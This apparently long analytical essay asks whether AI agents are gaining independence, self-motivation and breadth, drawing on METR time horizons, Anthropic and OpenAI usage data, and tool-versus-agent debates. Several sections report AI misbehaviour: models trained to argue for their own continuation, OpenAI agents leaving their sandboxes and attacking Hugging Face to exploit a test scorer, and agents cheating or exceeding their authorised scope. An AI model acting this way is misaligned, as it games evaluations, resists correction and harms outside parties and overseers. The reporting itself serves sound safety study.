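Other tests use direct questions about whether a model would rather continue. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a 2023 questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues found that models more often said they wanted to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. In the 2026 paper's own test, a small model must choose between the words "keep" and "stop". The paper warns that a preference for "keep" does not demonstrate a motive to survive. The competition for prize money supports this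 caution, because the models in it also had clear preferences but did no extra work to satisfy them.

Training can produce self-preserving behaviour even when a model has no task to finish. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on answers that favoured keeping the models running. Some answers gave reasons in the first person, for example that a shutdown would destroy what the model had learned about its users. Others recommended continuing and mentioned the same practical losses, but left out the model's personal stake. The researchers then tested the models in new situations. Another model talked to them for up to eight turns, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation.

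The models trained on first-person reasons showed the strongest self-preservation in unfamiliar situations. One of them, playing a university help-desk assistant during a move to new accounts, argued clearly for its own continuation and scored 8, although it neither refused to cooperate nor lied. Help-desk users don't ask for such an argument, so it must have come from the model's training. The researchers deliberately trained in this motive, as the designers of curious agents did, and it appeared only in what the model said.

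## Observation of AI agents at work

By 2026, people were giving AI agents a great deal of ordinary work, mostly in software, and the companies that sell the agents were keeping records. Causes are harder to identify in ordinary work than in experiments, which researchers simplify for that purpose. The records are most useful for judging independence, because they show how much agents finish without help and include cases in which agents did things nobody had asked for. Their main weakness is that companies often publish them about their own products, and outsiders can rarely check the figures.

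### How long a task an agent can finish alone

The usual measure of unaided work is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation in three steps.

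1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. METR runs an AI agent six times on each task and scores the results automatically.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

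The curve uses the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. We can write it as

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)<sup>*b*</sup>

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* determines how quickly the agent's chances fall as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 to 1. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which requires a shorter task. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and let *b* be 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

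| Success rate | Odds | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 10 minutes |

METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons and has found that they grow in very similar ways. The 50% figure may be good enough for someone who can quickly check the agent's work and ask it to try again. But suppose an agent has to complete ten tasks in a row unchecked, and its success on one doesn't affect the next. It would complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts if it had a 50% chance on each task, and about once in nine if it had an 80% chance.

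In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a news report on the evaluation, gives an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 55 hours and says that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours.

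The trend is clear despite this uncertainty. The estimated horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in 38 months, which is about eight doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If the true figure for Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours, the horizon doubled every 5.3 months, and if it was 55 hours, every 3.8 months. All three rates are faster than the doubling about every seven months that METR had found for 2019 to early 2025.

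METR says the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work by itself, as many people assume. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Solving a thousand one-hour problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task for METR is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

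METR's tasks are also easier in some ways than most jobs. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the whole work instead of letting a program check it. For instance, an agent might write code that passes every automatic test but that colleagues wouldn't want to maintain.

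The horizon is also weak evidence of breadth. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons for other kinds of task, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, though with less reliable data. These horizons showed similar exponential growth but differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so an agent that can manage a day of programming might manage only a few minutes of another kind of work.

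### How much people let agents do

Agents that can finish long tasks alone are not always used that way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

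METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. Part of the gap between that and 45 minutes comes from comparing human time with machine time. An agent that works five times as fast as a person finishes a five-hour task in one hour. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable but still concludes that people allow its models less autonomy than they could handle. Its main evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily, with no jump when a new model came out, which suggests that users were gradually learning to trust the agent. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. The length of a turn seems to depend at least as much on who is using the agent as on what the agent can do.

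New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They left it alone most of the time and stepped in when something looked wrong.

Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked over twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains it to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. Developers can therefore deliberately make an agent less independent even as its abilities improve, and a short turn may reflect its training more than an inability to continue.

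People also supplied most of the goals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the decisions in each session and attributed each to Claude or the user. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes over a hundred.

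This division of labour resembles Stross's serving hand, except that Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do the work. Claude's 30% share of the planning is not good evidence of self-motivation. If you ask a builder for a bigger kitchen and he suggests knocking through to the pantry, he has made a planning decision, but you chose to have a bigger kitchen. The figures probably overstate how much people direct Anthropic's agents overall, because they exclude sessions without a person taking part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use.

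### Can agents do AI research?

The sceptics of 2011 concluded that machines without the three traits would not set off an intelligence explosion. AI research is the best place to test that conclusion, because an explosion requires AI systems to build better ones. AI companies now measure how much of this work their agents do, and some outside researchers have also tested the agents.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, that it had built an "automated research intern", an AI that does clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, some of which would take an experienced scientist several days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own metrics, as Fortune (2026) noted. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. This figure measures activity, so a day an agent spends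 on a bad idea counts as much as a day that leads to a discovery.

OpenAI's figures on human help are more informative about independence. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a small correction, and a program did the classifying, but an agent that finishes a task only because someone corrected it has not finished it independently. METR's agents get no such help, but their tasks come with clear instructions, which may explain why they can succeed without it.

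OpenAI also reported that high-level planning made up very little of the text its agents produced. This share probably understates the agents' influence, since a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while its code may take thousands of lines. But the company says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune, this researcher could set its own research questions.

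Anthropic published its own figures later in September, using a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the name for AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL4 or at AL3, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at AL5, where the AI would identify a problem itself, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and introduce a solution.

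News reports sometimes made AI agents' work sound more independent than it was. The word "drives" in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* suggests that Claude chooses the direction of the work. On Anthropic's scale, however, a person still provides the instruction and supervises the result.

Anthropic based the index on internal records such as messages between staff. An outsider would have to see those records to judge whether the company had drawn the line between AL3 and AL4 in the right place. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered an earlier Anthropic assessment, METR pointed out that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used. METR also thought the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of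 it.

Anthropic reports that Claude now writes most of its code, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people can't review the code as fast as Claude produces it. This limits how much agents can speed up the company's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no AI system can yet design and develop its successor by itself.

### Good engineers, poor researchers

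*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the best outside test of agents as researchers. Agents had already beaten human experts at some narrow research tasks, such as making a small language model train faster, where a program can measure every improvement. In much research, no program can do this, and a scientist has to decide which ideas are worth testing, what evidence would settle the question and when to give up.

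Kirgis and colleagues found two groups of researchers who had written papers for a leading AI conference but had not yet made them public, so an AI agent could not look up their results. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 for use of the model and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers from both groups then reviewed the agent's work as if for the conference.

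The agents did all the engineering without human help. They read the literature, repaired faulty computer set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer complained that an agent had tried a few unsuccessful methods and then concluded that no method could work.

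The agents began with sensible ideas, often similar to the ones the human researchers had started with, but gave up on them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their money. They had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have started again.

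These failures show a lack of breadth as much as a lack of independence. The agents had plenty of time and freedom but did not have the judgement to use them well. This was roughly what Knapp had expected when he said computers would complement human intelligence.

The test was small, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less sympathetic to a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all the same faults. Companies have since released stronger models, so the results may understate what agents can do now. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's models improved from 51% to 64% in five months on the company's own test of choosing the next step in a research project.

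Kirgis and colleagues also admit that nobody knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from trying thousands of small changes and keeping those that raise a score, agents could speed it up considerably even if they don't write good papers.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Even an agent with all three traits might fail to start an intelligence explosion, because improvements could become harder to find faster than the agent gets better at finding them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out the condition for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same.

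Their basic model has two feedback loops. One runs from the efficiency of today's algorithms to the discovery of better ones, since past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder. The other runs through the AI itself, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find still better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

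ε<sub>self</sub> + (ε<sub>A→C</sub> × ε<sub>C→R</sub>) > 1

- ε<sub>self</sub> is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new improvements.
- ε<sub>A→C</sub> is the effect of better algorithms on the AI's capabilities.
- ε<sub>C→R</sub> is the effect of the AI's capabilities on the rate of new improvements.

Suppose these are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8. If algorithms become twice as efficient, improvements arrive about 1.74 (2<sup>0.8</sup>) times as fast. But the algorithms being improved are now twice as good, so annual percentage growth falls by about 13%, and progress gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and the last number rises to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1. The same doubling then raises annual percentage growth by about 7%, and the next doubling comes sooner.

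Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration. They measured capabilities on an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They found that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was 9%. Compounded over ten points, a 9% gain makes research about 2.4 times as productive, while a 15% gain makes it about four times as productive.

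The estimate depends on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, and people can easily misjudge their own speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the figure seems to have been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The loops could also weaken if human judgement, data or computing power runs short. AI can keep progressing without this acceleration as long as companies keep adding researchers and computers.

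The sceptics' conclusion has held up so far, but only some of the evidence supports their reasoning. Agents still need human judgement and supervision, as Knapp expected, but they have not needed self-motivation. By August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and none needed a desire of its own to build a better AI. The feedback could also remain too weak even if agents had every trait the sceptics said they would lack.

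### Breaking into Hugging Face

In the July 2026 incident mentioned earlier, OpenAI's agents went far beyond what anyone had asked of them. The company was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

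In an early account, The Decoder reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the exercises. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to the agents' wish to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

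Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. At least one agent took no part in the attack because it considered the activity malicious.

OpenAI gave the agents their original goal, which was to do well on the exercises. It did not tell them to investigate the scorer, but knowing how a scorer works helps with getting a high score. The agents resembled a pupil who is set an exam and decides to break into the school office to read the marking guide. If this is the whole explanation, the incident is strong evidence of independence, in the sense of acting outside instructions, but not of self-motivation. It would also be an example of the instrumental reasoning that Omohundro predicted.

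The agents may also have had a goal before they started the task. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores, so a model trained heavily with it might care about scores in general, even when the user cares about something else. Similarly, a pupil who looks for the marking guide may want to pass one exam, or may have a habit of looking for marking guides everywhere. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give the agents a task in which a high score plainly conflicts with what the user wants, and see which they choose. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate serious incidents to find out which motives were involved and how training and deployment produced them.

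The investigators had good access by industry standards but only a few days, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. An agent's written reasons are also imperfect evidence of why it acts. The agents' pattern of behaviour is more convincing, because hundreds of them kept working on the scorer for days when they could have been doing the exercises.

### How common such behaviour is

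The Hugging Face incident was unusually large, but METR has documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and OpenAI found in July that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It is often unclear why an agent oversteps. It may be pursuing a score, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten an instruction.

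Some of the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study ignored instructions without any sign of a hidden aim. They spent less than the minimum time set for exploring ideas and exceeded the paper's nine-page limit. Exceeding the limit probably shows carelessness rather than ambition. The researchers also looked for cheating and found no significant amount. The agents started with exciting claims and dropped them when the evidence turned out to be weak. These were different models from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and they had no automatic scorer to fool, so neither group should be treated as typical of all agents.

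Figures from ordinary use suggest that AI agents seriously overstep in only a small share of their actions. Anthropic says that a monitoring system checks its internal agents' actions before they take effect. According to Mint, the system analysed over a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. The block rate is not a reliable measure of misbehaviour, because a monitor can block harmless actions and miss harmful ones. Even at this low rate, the system blocked about 21,000 decisions in the month, or nearly 700 a day.

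In Anthropic's earlier study of its customers' agents, about 73% of actions seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Anthropic had Claude estimate these figures from limited information, and Claude could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. The results are reassuring about the average action, but they don't rule out rare disasters.

### Agents in open-ended settings

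Agents look most self-motivated when they run for days without a particular request. AI Village, a project by the non-profit AI Digest, gives several agents their own computers and a group chat, and lets the public watch. The agents divide up work, argue and get distracted with little supervision. But the organisers choose their goals, such as raising money for charity. The project is therefore useful for studying how agents organise themselves over a long period, though it provides little evidence of what they would do without a goal.

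Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, seems closer to an experiment in self-motivation. AI agents are supposed to write the posts, and people only to read them. But a person has to set up each agent and can tell it what to write, so readers can't tell from a post whether the agent or its owner chose the subject. Many readers still took some posts, which discuss consciousness or complain about human owners, as signs that the agents had interests of their own.

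The timing of a post is a partial clue to whether a person prompted it. Many of these agents run on a timer that wakes them at regular intervals, so a post that fits the schedule is less likely to come from a person's sudden instruction than one that arrives at an odd time. But a scheduled post may still follow standing instructions from the agent's owner, such as an instruction given a week earlier to start a religion.

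The same problem affects more practical agents. Anthropic gave some of its highest autonomy ratings to routine checks on whether computer systems were working, which agents perform whenever a timer prompts them. These checks scored 8 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. As with an alarm clock, no one asks for each check, but someone set the timer because they wanted the checks done.

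## Whether people will build these traits in

Even if intelligence doesn't require independence, self-motivation and breadth, people could deliberately build these traits into AI systems because they are useful or sell well. Stross's prediction of a "serving hand" and no "commanding brain" was about this kind of choice.

Stross did want some initiative, though. In *Three arguments against the singularity* he hoped for computers that take hints, so that people would no longer have to spell out every instruction. Someone who asks a robot housekeeper for milk doesn't want to have to say which shop to try or what to do if it has run out. A robot that decides these things itself is independent in that it can finish a task without help, but its only goal is still to fetch its owner's milk.

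Ramez Naam makes nearly the same distinction in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first posted on Stross's blog. He sees a "huge lack of incentive" to build an AI with a will of its own, since few people would buy a self-driving car that might ask for a raise or refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods. But he expects plenty of demand for an AI secretary that can take complex instructions, carry them out and deal with other people for its owner. He also thought the lack of incentive explained why so little work was being done on human-level AI. That explanation has held up poorly, because companies have since spent enormous sums on machines that reason, even though they don't need those machines to be sentient or wilful.

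### Karnofsky's case for tools

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the institute. One of his objections was that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. He thought people should expect tool AI instead, and gave the example of Google Maps, which scores each possible route and displays the best one, but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it.

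Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short programs with the same first step. Each calculates from the available data which action would most increase some quantity, such as the speed of a journey. The tool then displays that action, its likely results and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out. In most software the calculation is separate from what follows, so a programmer can add either second step. Watson, for instance, spoke its answers aloud on *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top candidates with a score for each instead.

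Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to describe the tool version as wanting anything, so even a superintelligent tool would have no reason to trick its user. He distinguished it from an "oracle", which has goals and answers questions from inside a box. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it. It could even take part in self-improvement, through a process that stopped after a set number of rounds and produced a better tool. Intelligence could then grow a great deal without any machine having a motive, which would contradict both the sceptics of 2011 and the Singularity Institute.

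Karnofsky considered one kind of pressure to build agents, though critics often say he overlooked such pressure. He discussed a race in which a team releases an agent to gain power before its rivals do. He argued that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's theories about safe goals, so working to stop such people would be more useful. This is a reasonable criticism of the institute's priorities, but in making it he accepts that some people may build agents.

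Karnofsky paid less attention to ordinary convenience, and his examples were all programs whose users have time to think. Many programs act without asking because a recommendation would come too late to be useful. When a car begins to skid, its stability control brakes one of the wheels within a fraction of a second. The car would be off the road before the driver could read and approve a suggestion.

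Yudkowsky also replied in 2012, arguing that tool AI would be hard to build and was not obviously how AGI should or would develop, according to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* Part of the difficulty is displaying the answer. A route fits on a map, but if a tool recommends a new drug after a billion-step calculation, its summary has to leave out nearly everything, and a patient's life may depend on what it omits. The person still makes the decision but can't check the reasons for it.

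### Gwern's economic argument

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that we should expect agents both because they will be worth more money than tool AIs and because they will be more intelligent.

The economic argument is that human approval slows a program down. If a person has to approve each action of a trading program, for example, his employer gains more by removing him as the program gets better. People would slow AI design in the same way. Gwern also points out that advice is usually a substitute for what people want. A driver who asks for directions would rather get to his destination without driving.

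People may stop supervising a tool even if nobody decides to turn it into an agent. A driver who has followed a thousand good directions from a navigation app no longer checks the map, and after a few years he may be unable to find the way without the app. The app still only displays a route, but in practice that route determines where the car goes.

A tool may also recommend that people give it more control. *Tools want to become agents* observes that someone who asks a tool for the best plan usually wants one that makes good use of everything available, which includes the tool itself. If a delivery firm asked how to cut delays, the tool might sensibly answer that the firm should let it direct the lorries. It could give this answer without having any ambition, and the firm's managers would still have to agree.

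Gwern accepts that laws, and the fear of rare disasters or of a whole fleet failing at once, could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. Even without these obstacles, the economic argument supports only one of the traits that the sceptics denied. A trading firm replaces a human trader with a program to make money faster, and it would have no use for a program that formed its own opinions about what money is for.

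### Gwern's learning argument

Gwern's other claim is that a system learns better if it can choose its actions. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a new material cracks. Each test shows only whether a fresh sample cracks at one temperature. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, each result halves it, and ten tests narrow it to less than one degree:

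1,000 / 2<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.98

If she has to use temperatures someone else picked at random, she will need about 2,000 tests on average to narrow the range that far. She could already have predicted the results of most of them.

The advantage is greater when success takes a long sequence of correct steps. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick up a cup, so a recording of a million random movements may contain no success to learn from, but an arm that repeats and varies its most promising movements can improve. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Learning to predict the next move in human games made it about as good as a professional, and it became superhuman only after playing against itself.

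Gwern adds a brief proof that agents can't do worse than tools, because an agent can do nothing whenever that is the better choice. He acknowledges that this works only if the agent has learned when to do nothing.

Language models are mixed evidence for the learning argument. Predicting a fixed collection of text is about as passive as learning can be, yet it made the models much broader than AlphaGo. So a system can gain broad knowledge without acting. But developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, and have relied heavily on this kind of practice to improve the models' mathematics and programming. It also seems to have supplied much of their skill at long tasks.

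Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include choosing which part of a picture to examine closely and which example to study next. A program can do either without affecting anything outside the computer. The engineer's method of halving the range is more efficient than random testing, but using it would not give a program a goal in the world or a reason to disobey her. Karnofsky's tool could provide most of the same benefit by recommending the next temperature and waiting for her to run the test. She would lose time, so the question is again an economic one.

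### Drexler's many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) accepts that AI will automate almost everything but doubts that this requires a general agent. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", in which each system does a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a part or checking someone else's design for faults. One service develops new services, so the whole collection can be as broad as any superintelligence even though no single system is well-rounded.

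AI research would be divided in the same way. One system might propose a new training method, another test it and a third compare the results, with people setting the aims. Progress could then speed up as each improvement helped to produce the next, and Drexler thinks this is the most direct route to an intelligence explosion. The explosion would produce agents but would not need them to drive it. Even if Munkittrick's sceptics were right about every individual machine, they could then be wrong to rule out an explosion.

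Drexler also gives a commercial reason why machines may have little individuality. A thousand self-driving cars that pool their data gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and the training cost per car is a thousandth as high. A car that learned only from its own experience, as a person does, would be a worse product. Companies therefore have less incentive to build machines with separate life histories, although pooling data would not prevent all the cars from acquiring the same unwanted goal.

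In discussing competition, Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions, which may have to be very fast, from strategic ones, which people can usually take at their own pace. He calls the arguments for handing strategy to AI "surprisingly weak". As an invented example, suppose an AI makes 1,000 small decisions in a project, taking one second for each. A person would need more than eight hours to check them all at 30 seconds each, but only half an hour to settle the project's three main choices at ten minutes each.

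| What people decide | Total time |
|---|---|
| They check every small decision | 8 hours 37 minutes |
| They settle only the three main choices | 47 minutes |
| Nothing | 17 minutes |

Letting the AI handle the details saves the company nearly eight hours, and letting it also set the direction saves only another half an hour. Few businesses would give up control of their strategy to save half an hour. But if the AI becomes ten times faster, the project takes 32 minutes when people set the direction and less than two minutes when the AI does. Human choices then take up almost all of the project's time, and a company whose rivals have handed those choices to AI may feel it has to do the same. Drexler's argument works best where a better decision is worth more than a faster one.

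Drexler concedes that there is no sharp boundary between safe services and dangerous agents, and that people will probably build AGI "unless actively prevented", because so many want to. He also warns that services working together might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Something similar happened when OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. Developers have also relied more on single models that can do many jobs than Drexler's account suggests. It is often cheaper to give one model different instructions than to build a hundred specialised systems.

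### A scientist that doesn't act

A more recent proposal is to build AI without agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that the leading companies are heading toward general agents that could do almost any task a person can. It cites experiments in which agents deceived people or pursued goals nobody had given them, and recommends building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty.

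Such a system could help human scientists, including those who work on AI safety. It could also check the actions of agents that other people build. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was above some limit. The limit would have to be very low. If an agent takes a million actions and each has just under a one in a thousand chance of causing harm, a limit of one in a thousand blocks none of them, and about a thousand will cause harm.

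Bengio and his co-authors appeal to researchers, developers and policymakers to prefer this design, but they don't claim that the market will choose it, and they expect some people to build agents despite the risks. Their proposal is evidence that informed people want AI without self-motivation, which supports Stross, and that they doubt companies will stop there. In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. To win over ordinary buyers as well, a Scientist AI would have to be nearly as useful as the agents it competes with, and one that serves only as a guardrail can't do the agents' work.

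### What companies have built and bought

Buyers have mostly behaved as Gwern expected. *The state of AI in 2026*, which McKinsey published in August, reported that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who said AI had affected their earnings stayed at 37%. Many firms therefore seem to be buying agents in the hope of profits they haven't yet seen, and some may cut back if those profits don't appear. The figures are also self-reported, and a firm that uses an agent to answer invoices can truthfully say it is scaling up its use of agents.

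Agents attract interest partly because a company can copy them. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled the economic effects of two extreme cases. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their jobs. In "Agent World", AI systems can replicate themselves and do tasks at least as well as people without supervision. As a rough illustration, a firm of 100 people whose tools double everyone's output does the work of 200. If it instead ran 1,000 agents that each did a person's job, it would do the work of 1,100, and could add more agents without hiring anybody.

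OpenAI plans to build an automated researcher. If the system chose its own questions, it would need more initiative than any product Stross described, but it could still work for an employer. A drug company may let a chemist decide which compounds to study because it expects her to find something it can sell, and it would object if she spent the year on unrelated research.

Companies have also held agents back for being too independent. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did this despite having strong commercial reasons to release a more capable agent.

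The decision supports Stross's view that customers don't want a machine that goes beyond its instructions, but gives less support to his expectation that developers would leave such behaviour out. OpenAI presumably did not want it either, yet found it in a finished model, so it must have come from training or from how the model interpreted its tasks. Market pressure can keep a trait out of released products only if developers notice it first. One shelved release is also weak evidence of what a company would do if a rival were about to launch something similar.

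### Unaided work and goals of one's own

All this is evidence of demand for AI that can work unaided. The firms in McKinsey's survey were buying agents to do the firms' own work, and there is little sign that many customers want an AI that decides for itself what to care about. Naam's secretary, which carries out complicated instructions and has no will of its own, is close to what companies now advertise.

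There are a few exceptions, such as Anissimov and the reader who told Stross he would build a self-regarding machine if he could. A few enthusiasts could matter a great deal if a small group could build a superintelligence, since even a market in which 99 of 100 systems were tools would contain an agent. Training a leading model currently costs far more than most enthusiasts can afford, but they can give a published model a standing goal and leave it running.

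Some people also like an AI to appear to have motives. A companion app may tell its user that it missed her, and she may pay for the app partly because of such messages. Naam expected people to want "the semblance of sentience" more than real sentience. The company that runs the app sends these messages to keep her subscription, and the app can produce them without any motives of its own, using only a timer and a suitable sentence.

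More surprisingly, there is strong demand for some goals that the current user did not supply, which count as self-motivation. Developers train their models to refuse to help make weapons, even when the user insists. Naam joked about a car that won't enter certain neighbourhoods, and Stross didn't want his car to argue with him, but other people may insist that a car refuse some of its passenger's orders. If a passenger wants his car to drive past a school at 90 miles an hour, the parents, the insurer and the manufacturer's lawyers all want it to refuse.

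Developers set these built-in goals, with some influence from laws and customers. An AI with such goals is still a long way from choosing its own purpose. But nobody can predict self-motivation from what the buyer wants, since the buyer is only one of the people who decide. These goals also give an AI system practice at putting a lasting goal above an instruction. If the developers have described the goal badly, a self-driving car may refuse to take a patient to hospital because the road passes a school.

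### What AI researchers expect

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about arguments for and against worrying about advanced AI. Their answers fell into two clusters, which Field called "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Of all respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

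The two labels combine separate questions: whether an AI is a tool or an agent, and whether people can control it. Most AI companies are trying to sell a controllable agent, which fits neither label. A tool can also be uncontrollable, since a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't take it back. With only 111 respondents, it is also hard to tell whether there are two camps or a continuous range of opinion that a researcher has divided in the middle. The link between worry and familiarity with instrumental convergence is ambiguous too, because learning about the idea may make people worry, or worried people may be the ones who read about it.

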